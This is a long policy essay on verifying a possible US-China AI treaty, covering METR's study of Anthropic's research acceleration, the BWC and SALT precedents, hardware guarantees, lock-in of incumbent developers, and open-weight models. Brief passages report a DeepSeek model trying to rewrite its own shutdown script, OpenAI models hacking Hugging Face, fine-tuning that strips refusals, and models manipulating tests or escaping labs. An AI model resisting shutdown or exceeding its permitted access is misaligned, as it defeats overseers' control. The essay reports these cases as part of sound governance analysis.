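METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a useful test of what outsiders can learn when a company wants to help them. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and that METR does not accept payment for its work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

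*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access was better than it had expected. The access included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, though METR did not ask to try those models itself. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse particular requests and remove confidential information before publication. In October, Anthropic also announced that six METR employees had workspace in its offices and could use internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions under that arrangement too.

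METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration varied with the data and method used. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

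The cause of the acceleration was even harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person may write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. A treaty inspector who relied on interviews would have to interpret many such figures.

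METR was much more confident about compute, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. So with good access, outsiders could settle a question about how much computing a company was doing, but not why its research had sped up. This gives some reason to think that outsiders could verify Article 1, and to doubt that they could verify Article 2.

The assessment also showed how a public declaration can leave out important doubts. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report was less certain, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that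 the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A foreign government that read only the public version could have become too confident, even if no one had lied to it.

Readers of METR's report are in a similar position, because Anthropic redacted so much of it. According to METR, the company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's reason is fair, because competitors can use evidence of how a company speeds up its research to speed up their own. It would be stronger if the inspectors worked for the Chinese government. Gan cites a more general argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who wrote in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can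 threaten security.

A hostile state would have much less information. It could see released models, published scores, job advertisements and large data centres. It would probably not know when an unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, a date that Brinsa considers one of the most useful in METR's assessment. By then the model may already be helping to build its successor. Spies might discover the date, but their government might be unable to show its evidence without exposing them, and the accused state could deny everything.

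Automated checks might reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. Scher describes AI systems that would read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it appeared to contain forbidden research. The inspectors would see fewer secrets, but they would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that the reviewing system was competent and honest. Negotiators could not settle that in a few weeks. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, even with a willing host.

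### The Shenzhen understanding

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 is vague and difficult to check. Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the two leaders met in Shenzhen. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as AsiaOne reported.

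Those versions would prohibit different things. The table applies them to some invented cases.

| Invented case | Humans involved in any military decision | Humans involved in launching major operations |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system on a ship shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an order | Breach | Probably allowed |
| A general orders an air campaign, and AI then chooses and strikes targets without review | Breach | Probably allowed, because a human launched the campaign |
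| AI starts a cyberattack on a power grid without an order | Breach | Depends on whether the attack is a major military operation |
| An officer approves 300 targets chosen by AI in ten minutes | Depends on the meaning of "involved" | Depends on the meaning of "involved" |

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent is the Treasury secretary, and armed forces would normally want such an instruction from their own chain of command. Xi's statement in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control is broader and even less specific than any of Bessent's versions.

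The two governments could improve the wording by listing the operations they consider major and requiring a named officer to authorise each one after reviewing the evidence. But a country under attack would see missiles or failing computers, and could not tell from either whether a person had approved the attack. To prove that someone had, the attacker would have to reveal command procedures that armed forces guard closely.

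In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This earlier promise is much less vague than the understanding because it covers a single, easily named decision. But it has the same difficulty, since neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to confirm it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the classic example of an unverified ban. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. Britain had proposed a treaty with a procedure for investigating complaints of biological attacks, but the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspection. The treaty that opened for signature in April 1972 provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN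 Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The central rule also depends on intentions. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The early stages of both can look much the same, so even an inspector inside the building might not be able to tell them apart without knowing what the scientists were planning.

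The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries that formally look after the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that Soviet leaders created in the early 1970s. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the convention gave them no way to find out that they were wrong.

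In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and raised the matter in 1980, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and nobody could inspect the facility. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, an American and Russian team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

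Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, finally exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work in detail. British and American leaders confronted the Soviet government privately, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. In 1992 Yeltsin ordered the offensive programme to end, although Western governments continued to doubt that it had stopped completely.

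States later tried to add verification, negotiating a protocol from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets. Anthropic's argument for its redactions is similar, and negotiators at a rushed AI conference would face the same objection with much less time to answer it.

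The case is strong evidence that a major power can run a large secret programme for years under an unverified ban. It is weaker evidence about the effects of haste, since the negotiators had several years and faced no emergency.

### What unverified promises can still do

The convention was still of some use because it required each party to outlaw the banned activities at home. Britain did so in 1974 and the United States in 1990, so a scientist or company in either country could be prosecuted without a foreign inspector being involved. The convention also strengthened an existing taboo. No government now openly claims to possess biological weapons, whereas several openly boast of their nuclear ones. The convention is only partly responsible for this, since the Geneva Protocol had banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925.

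A treaty also lets people inside a secret programme report it as a violation. Pasechnik might have defected anyway, but the convention made his information evidence that the Soviet Union had broken a promise, and Western leaders could use that evidence when they demanded access.

An AI ban might have similar effects. Scher informally estimates that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on researchers believing that their governments will enforce the law. Investors and well-known companies would plausibly leave the field quickly, but a state determined to continue in secret could hire some of the people they let go.

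Leaders could make reporting easier by giving clear orders, as CIA director James Schlesinger did in 1973 when he told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Money also helps. Scher cites an American scheme for reporting financial crime that offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI researchers have already shown some willingness to speak up. Wagman (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI.

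These benefits would be uneven, because a promise restrains a government more when independent courts can enforce the resulting law and journalists can report violations. An American researcher who exposed a secret project might lose their career, while a Chinese researcher would probably risk much more. American negotiators might therefore suspect that an unverified treaty would bind their own companies but not Chinese laboratories. Chinese negotiators might not be very reassured by American openness either, remembering how much secret weapons research the United States has conducted. Both sides would also have to consider that the treaty could falsely reassure them.

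### Pacts that do not depend on trust

Wagman thinks the United States and China could agree on limits without trusting each other. She previously led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the international body that sets standards in that field. She proposes negotiating when to slow or stop AI development instead of how fast it should go. The governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of its own research, models trying harder to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

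She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that each government prefers to comply. This is a sensible standard, but her warning signs differ greatly in how well they meet it. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing a large increase in chips, but METR struggled to measure AI's growing share of research even with Anthropic's help. Such a pact would probably work better if the observable signs triggered the brake and the others triggered only talks.

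Another approach is to build verification into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding a small guarantee processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had behaved, or prevent it from doing forbidden work. A government would then need to trust the device but not the company or country using it.

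Rivals would suspect a device designed by the other side. Aarne and Petrie suggest several solutions, including a joint design in which engineers from both sides justify every choice. If the two sides could not work together that closely, each could supply its own processor for the same chip. The processors would check the same activity, and the chip would lock if their results differed. Each country could then rely on its own processor, although both would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

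They would also have to trust the factories. An international body would watch production and test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine a share p of the devices and n of them are faulty, the chance of picking at least one faulty device is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one faulty device when 1,000 are faulty, and a more than 99 percent chance when 5,000 are. Sampling is therefore likely to catch large-scale cheating but unlikely to catch a handful of altered chips, even if the test never misses a fault. That may be good enough for a rule like Article 1, because training a model above 10^26 FLOP takes thousands of chips.

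Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could expand relatively quickly, starting with a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology. A high-assurance system would take longer, and existing commercial security designs may be too weak for rival states to rely on. Manufacturers would also have to start producing the new processors. An agreement signed this winter would need some other arrangement for the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist.

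## Terms that favour the developers already ahead

Article 3 of the specimen agreement would be easier to check than Articles 1 and 2, since anyone could read the Annex and see which developers may train above 10^26 FLOP. But the list would stay the same while the industry changed, so the companies leading on the day of signature would keep a legal privilege over everyone else, however their technology or conduct changed later.

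Lock-in here means that a rule preserves an advantage after the reason for it has gone. For example, ministers could fairly exempt five companies if only those five have secure data centres and staff who know how to test powerful models. But if a sixth company has both three years later and still cannot get an exemption, the rule is locking in the first five companies' advantage.

Many rules burden newcomers without locking in the leaders' advantage. If every developer had to pass a $20 million safety audit before a large training run, a start-up would feel the cost much more than Google would. But the start-up could raise the money and pass, and the audit would still serve a purpose. To tell a burden from lock-in, it helps to ask whether an outsider can qualify by its own efforts, and whether negotiators would choose the same rule again today.

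A treaty can lock in an advantage for particular companies, particular states or both. The Annex in Article 3 lists companies. If it instead gave the United States and China ten exemptions each and let them choose the holders, American companies could displace one another, but a company in India or France could not get an exemption. An advantage locked in for states is probably harder to undo, because states rarely disappear and each has a say over any change to the treaty.

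### Lock-in without a list of names

Negotiators can also favour incumbents without naming anyone, most mildly through compliance costs. If reports, audits and security cost every developer $10 million a year, they take up 10 percent of a $100 million budget but only 0.1 percent of a $10 billion one. These costs burden smaller developers, but they don't lock in the incumbents' lead unless incumbents get the requirements written around their own systems or the paperwork continues after the risk has passed.

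A freeze has a stronger effect because it fixes the current ranking. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, based roughly on their existing strength. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP but let companies keep running models they had already trained. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level in mid-2025. Their owners could sell access for as long as the ban lasted, possibly decades, while nobody could legally train a competitor with as much compute. This advantage would be limited because many of those models have published weights that newcomers could also use.

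Whoever controls the body that decides on changes to the agreement can preserve all these advantages. Under Article 5, any party with a listed developer could block an amendment that opened the list to other developers.

### Article 3 in practice

Imagine experienced researchers start a company in Toronto in 2028, with excellent security and a plan to train a model with 3 x 10^26 FLOP. The company is not listed in the Annex. It could sell itself to a listed developer, pay one to do the training, or move to a country outside the treaty. Selling or paying would enrich a listed developer, and moving would put the training run where no party to the treaty could supervise it.

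A listed developer that fell behind would keep its exemption. It could train large models for unlisted customers, or a richer company could buy it for its place on the list. Article 3 doesn't specify whether an exemption passes to a new owner.

A developer would not lose its place for bad conduct either. OpenAI would almost certainly have been on any list that governments drew up in early 2026, months before its models hacked Hugging Face. Under Article 3, only the US government could have disciplined the company, and it would have had a reason to be lenient, since removing a leading American developer from the frontier would help China.

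A listed company might also argue in court that the treaty had authorised the training run that caused the harm. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that complying with domestic AI legislation should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Article 3 could include a similar sentence about complying with the treaty.

Better training methods would let unlisted developers reach the listed developers' capabilities, but only after a delay. Suppose the listed developers start at the limit and their largest runs then grow 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI projected. After three years they would be using about 97 times the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, an unlisted developer at the limit would need another ln 97 / ln 6, or about 2.6, years to reach the capability the listed developers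 had at that point. This assumes that both have equally good methods.

Fixing Article 1 alone would widen the gap between listed and unlisted developers. If the ceiling fell sixfold a year to offset better methods, unlisted developers would stay at the capability achievable with 10^26 FLOP on the day of signature, while listed developers kept improving. Negotiators who fix Article 1 therefore need to fix Article 3 as well.

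### The 1967 rule

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known agreement that divides its members by what they had done before a certain date. It opened for signature in July 1968 and defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Other members accept IAEA inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

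The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a device before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it can never qualify, however carefully it looks after its weapons, and it could join the treaty only by giving them up. Indian politicians have called this nuclear apartheid. In 2008, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports made an exception that let India buy civilian nuclear technology from outside the treaty, without changing the treaty's cutoff date.

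There is a good case for the date, however, because admitting any state to the privileged group once it had tested a weapon would have rewarded testing. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but even today there are only nine. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets some of the credit for keeping the number down.

The date was set to stop nuclear weapons spreading, and that reason still applies, so the date itself is not clearly lock-in. The complaint about disarmament is stronger. The other members expected the five to work towards giving up their nuclear weapons, but all five still have them, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without setting a deadline for disarmament.

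Article 3 would have the same defence if its purpose were to stop any more developers from reaching the frontier. But its exemption depends on government supervision, so a newcomer that accepted equally strict supervision would have an equally good claim to it. The list of leading AI developers also changes faster than the list of nuclear powers. A list drawn up in 2020 would have left out Anthropic, founded in 2021, and DeepSeek, founded in 2023.

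### The Executive Council and the consortium

MIRI's draft would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the technical body that runs the agreement, and each member could veto that body's decisions. The two countries could invite others into their discussions and could expand the Council. Because the Council decides by consensus, they would presumably choose who joined.

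The founders' powers extend to individual training runs. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer in any member country would have to submit its training code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company training a modest model would therefore need permission from the governments of its two strongest competitors, while France would have no such power over American or Chinese companies. The technical body could exempt activities such as medical AI from the training limits, but either founder could veto the exemption.

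Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that no agreement would work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules faster. They also compare it with the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, and the agency's wider membership elects 22 of them. MIRI's draft is fairer to companies than to states, since its ban on frontier training covers American and Chinese developers too.

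An international project could concentrate development still further. A policy paper behind Miotti's draft treaty suggested exempting a Multinational AGI Consortium from the limit on compute, but the treaty text omits this exemption. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. With no legal rival, the consortium could stop for a year to study a worrying result, which a company in a race cannot easily do. Member states could also share the benefits instead of leaving them to one company's shareholders.

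But exempting an international consortium from the limit is hard to reconcile with the reason for having one. If nobody knows how to control a model above the limit, the model could escape from an international laboratory as well as from a private one. If exceeding the limit is safe, governments will ask why their own hospitals or armies may not do it. Negotiators would have to argue that the consortium could work more slowly and carefully than anyone else, and write rules that require it to.

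A consortium could also entrench today's leading developers indirectly. If it hired its staff and rented its data centres from them, it might in effect give them the exemption. Founding states could also set terms for later members that keep the best access for themselves.

### Evidence from data-protection law

The best evidence on whether compliance costs favour large firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as showing advertisements and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the top suppliers than the others,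 and the paper reports that market concentration rose by 17 percent.

A common index of market concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If four suppliers' shares changed from 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent to 49, 29, 14 and 8 percent, the index would rise 17 percent, from 3,000 to about 3,500.

Much of the increase came from suppliers that Google and Facebook owned. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, the group regulators examined most closely. In a 2020 presentation, they suggested that large firms have more resources for compliance and that websites may also choose them because their products are better.

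*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews findings that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1 percent and firms' data storage by 26 percent, but raised production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. It considers the most reliable finding to be that small firms bore the cost while large ones gained from the resulting concentration. Small firms may also struggle to work out what a law requires. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a study of 15 British technology start-ups whose efforts to comply were often misdirected.

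These studies make it plausible that reporting and auditing duties in an AI treaty would help incumbents, especially if customers saw a large developer as the safer legal choice. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be, because the GDPR also applies to small firms. A rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP covers only developers that can afford a very large training run, and they can probably afford lawyers. The studies also provide little evidence about Article 3, which excludes newcomers instead of raising their costs.

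### The September 2026 lawsuit

American competition law offers some protection against private deals among leading AI developers, but probably not much against a treaty they help to write. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

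According to the plaintiffs, most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that these statements amounted to an agreement, and similar opinions alone would probably not be enough.

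The suit concerns a slower product, not the exclusion of newcomers. A slowdown by four companies might help a fifth catch up. But the four could lock in their lead if they also persuaded governments to restrict everyone else. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, and American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims, so the companies could probably ask for Article 3 without breaking competition law.

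Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies did not need to wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Diplomats might borrow wording from such a bill after an incident, just as they might the figure of 10^26.

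The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has met a lot of suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption as broad, and "moat-digging" here means building barriers against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

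Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated law. By that reasoning, an exemption in a treaty would be even worse. The companies' safety concerns may still be sincere, since a company can believe in a slowdown and also profit from one.

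### Dependence on incumbents in a crisis

Ministers who relied on the leading companies for information after an incident would have trouble separating technical advice from commercial interest. When OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about using pretraining loss as a limit, outsiders could compare their arguments and data. Ministers meeting one company in private might hear only that company's arguments.

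Wilkinson and colleagues warn that unprepared governments and companies could be "locked out" of the order that follows a crisis. They also note that many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about access than about writing their own rules. If rushed, these countries might accept poor terms in exchange for a promise of access.

They recommend giving public AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, beyond advising and monitoring risks. This could make governments less dependent on the companies, provided the institutes already had access to the most powerful models and employed staff who understood them. A government would find it very hard to arrange either after the incident.

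### The case for fewer developers

Some concentration among frontier developers would make an agreement work better. Repeating METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic once a year would take about three full-time staff for five companies and about 30 for 50 companies. Inspections that rival states trusted would need many more staff, and few people have the skills to carry them out. With fewer developers, thieves would also have fewer places from which to steal dangerous model weights.

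High thresholds can also protect small firms, because most start-ups and universities fall far below them. India's data-protection law similarly reserves its heaviest duties for the largest users of data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this the right response to the GDPR's effect on small firms.

Any deal may also need the incumbents' consent. The five nuclear powers would not have joined a treaty that required them to disarm at once. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so determined opposition from a few large companies could help to defeat one. A bad Annex might be worth accepting if the alternative were no limits on anyone.

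These are good arguments for having few frontier developers at a time, but those developers need not always be the same ones. A temporary privilege might also be enough to win incumbents' consent, since they would still gain a legal advantage during the years that matter most to their investors.

### Terms that would keep the benefits

Negotiators could replace the names in the Annex with conditions. A repaired article, also invented, might read:

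> Article 3. A developer may exceed the limit in Article 1 if it meets the security, testing and incident-reporting conditions in the Annex and an independent technical committee approves. Approval lasts two years, and the committee may withdraw it for a serious breach. Developers named at signature may use this exemption for 12 months before they must apply.

Diplomats could write this in a day, but experts would need months to agree on the conditions, and the 12 months would give them time. If the experts failed to agree, the incumbents would lose their privilege along with everyone else, so they would have a reason to help the experts reach agreement.

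The conditions for approval would have to concern safety rather than past achievement. If applicants needed experience of training models above 10^26 FLOP, newcomers would have no legal way to get it. Requiring them to show frontier capability by some other means would reward racing, much as recognising new nuclear powers would have rewarded weapons testing. To keep inspection manageable, negotiators could cap approvals at ten, for example, and let all qualified developers compete for them every two years. Incumbents would still have more experience and money, but they could lose their approvals.

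Shared access would help those who want to use powerful models without building them. The treaty could require approved developers to serve smaller companies and other countries on fair and equal terms, as owners of patents essential to mobile-phone standards commonly promise to do. Developers would still need to refuse dangerous customers, so an independent body should hear complaints about refusals. A consortium could also offer outside researchers supervised time on its computers. But access would not make these users developers, and it could be withdrawn in a political dispute unless the treaty protected it.

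The parties could lower compliance costs for small developers by paying for their first audits and publishing clear guidance. They could also add elected members to the Council in MIRI's draft and let independent inspectors approve training in countries other than the United States and China. Those two governments would probably insist on checking each other's training runs, but they have much less reason to demand a veto over a modest training run in France.

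## Unclear scope and open-weight models

Article 4 of the specimen agreement requires the parties to prevent the transfer of "covered systems" to non-parties. It does not define "transfer" or "covered systems", and it does not mention open weights.

Drafters can leave a gap like this because nobody thought of the question. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to write a chapter on them after ChatGPT was released in 2022. Drafters can also leave a gap on purpose, as constructive ambiguity. With more time they will often catch an oversight, but extra time does little to resolve deliberate ambiguity unless somebody concedes.

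### "Heavy" missiles in SALT I

The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement is a well-documented case of deliberate ambiguity. It froze the numbers of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May after two and a half years of talks. Where the two sides agreed, the text was exact. The United States could go from 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines to 710 on 44 if it gave up 54 older land-based launchers, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Under the text reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, modern missiles on any submarine, "regardless of type", counted towards the limit.

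Land-based missiles caused more trouble. Article II, which the National Academies reprint, banned the conversion of launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it defined neither word. The American delegation had proposed a definition based on volume, but the Soviet delegation had refused it. On the day of signature, the Americans therefore declared that they would treat any missile as heavy if it was significantly larger than the biggest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. This declaration was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union.

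In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into silos built for the SS-11. The SS-19 was about 50% larger by volume and carried up to six warheads, whereas most SS-11s carried one. American critics called this a violation, but the State Department conceded in 1978 that it was not, because the Soviet side had never accepted the American definition.

Even the numerical limit was ambiguous. The two sides had agreed not to increase the dimensions of a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. Making a cylinder 15 percent wider increases its volume by 32 percent (1.15² = 1.32), and making it 15 percent deeper as well brings the increase to 52 percent. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* shows that the SALT II treaty of 1979 set the limit at 32 percent by volume, in any combination of width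 and depth. SALT II also finally defined heavy missiles, as those heavier than the heaviest light missile already deployed. By then that missile was the SS-19, so the Soviet interpretation prevailed.

The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the ambiguities were deliberate and served Soviet strategic interests. Heritage is a conservative think tank and was hostile to the whole process, but the negotiating record supports it on this point. The Americans also knew what they were signing, and Nixon wanted an agreement at the Moscow summit. The agreement had some value because it limited the number of launchers, which both sides could count by satellite.

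Not every undefined term leads to trouble. The United States made a similar unilateral statement about mobile land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union did not openly deploy any of intercontinental range until the 1980s. But a government that relies on its own reading of a disputed word risks a bad outcome, as happened with the SS-19.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The American and Chinese governments announced their new dialogue under different names, although the White House said in September 2026 that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Chinese officials do not seem to have changed their vocabulary. Three weeks later, China's commerce ministry used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout its explanation of new export rules (Xie and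 Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

This could matter a lot in a treaty, though it hardly matters for a dialogue, where officials can discuss the same models under either name. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" (SI) for something much stronger than current AI. Scher and colleagues define it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If the English text of a treaty required governments to report serious SI incidents and the Chinese text required them to report serious AI incidents, an American lawyer could argue after an embarrassing accident that the model wasn't SI and there was nothing to report.

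The lawyer would probably lose, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a treaty's terms mean the same thing in both languages and, where they seem to differ, favors the meaning that best reconciles them. But such disputes can last decades. The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242, from 1967, calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, while the French reads more naturally as "from the territories". Diplomats still disagree about whether the resolution means all of those territories. AI negotiators could avoid this problem with one sentence equating the two terms and another defining them.

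### Why open weights are the hardest case

If a customer uses a closed model to attack a hospital, the company that runs it can block the customer, add a filter or switch the model off. A developer that has published its model's weights has none of these options. Thousands of users in dozens of countries may be running the model, none of them responsible for the others, so a treaty would have no single operator on whom it could place a duty.

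DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, acknowledged in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026 that it has less control over how people use a model once the weights are out, and that people who download the weights do not get the safeguards on its servers, as Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Those safeguards can make a large difference. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, had recently tested a DeepSeek model that tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

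Users can also alter the model itself. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on another 100 million tokens takes about 6 x 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100 chips could do that in roughly two hours at their rated speed. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such light training can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

Hardware gives governments some leverage over open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. Inspectors have a better chance of finding a data centre than a downloaded file. But running one copy slowly takes much less equipment, and for some kinds of misuse one copy would be enough.

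### How existing rules treat published weights

The EU AI Act exempts open-weight developers from only some of its paperwork. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under a free licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

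Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. It also does not cover the two-hour modification described above, which would use a tiny fraction of one percent of the original compute.

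The American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, by contrast, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because restricting them would achieve little when a better model was free. The exemption for published weights followed a long-standing principle of American export law that published technology may generally leave the country. Oddly, a company might have needed permission to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to post them online for the whole world. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before the principle was seriously tested on a model above the threshold.

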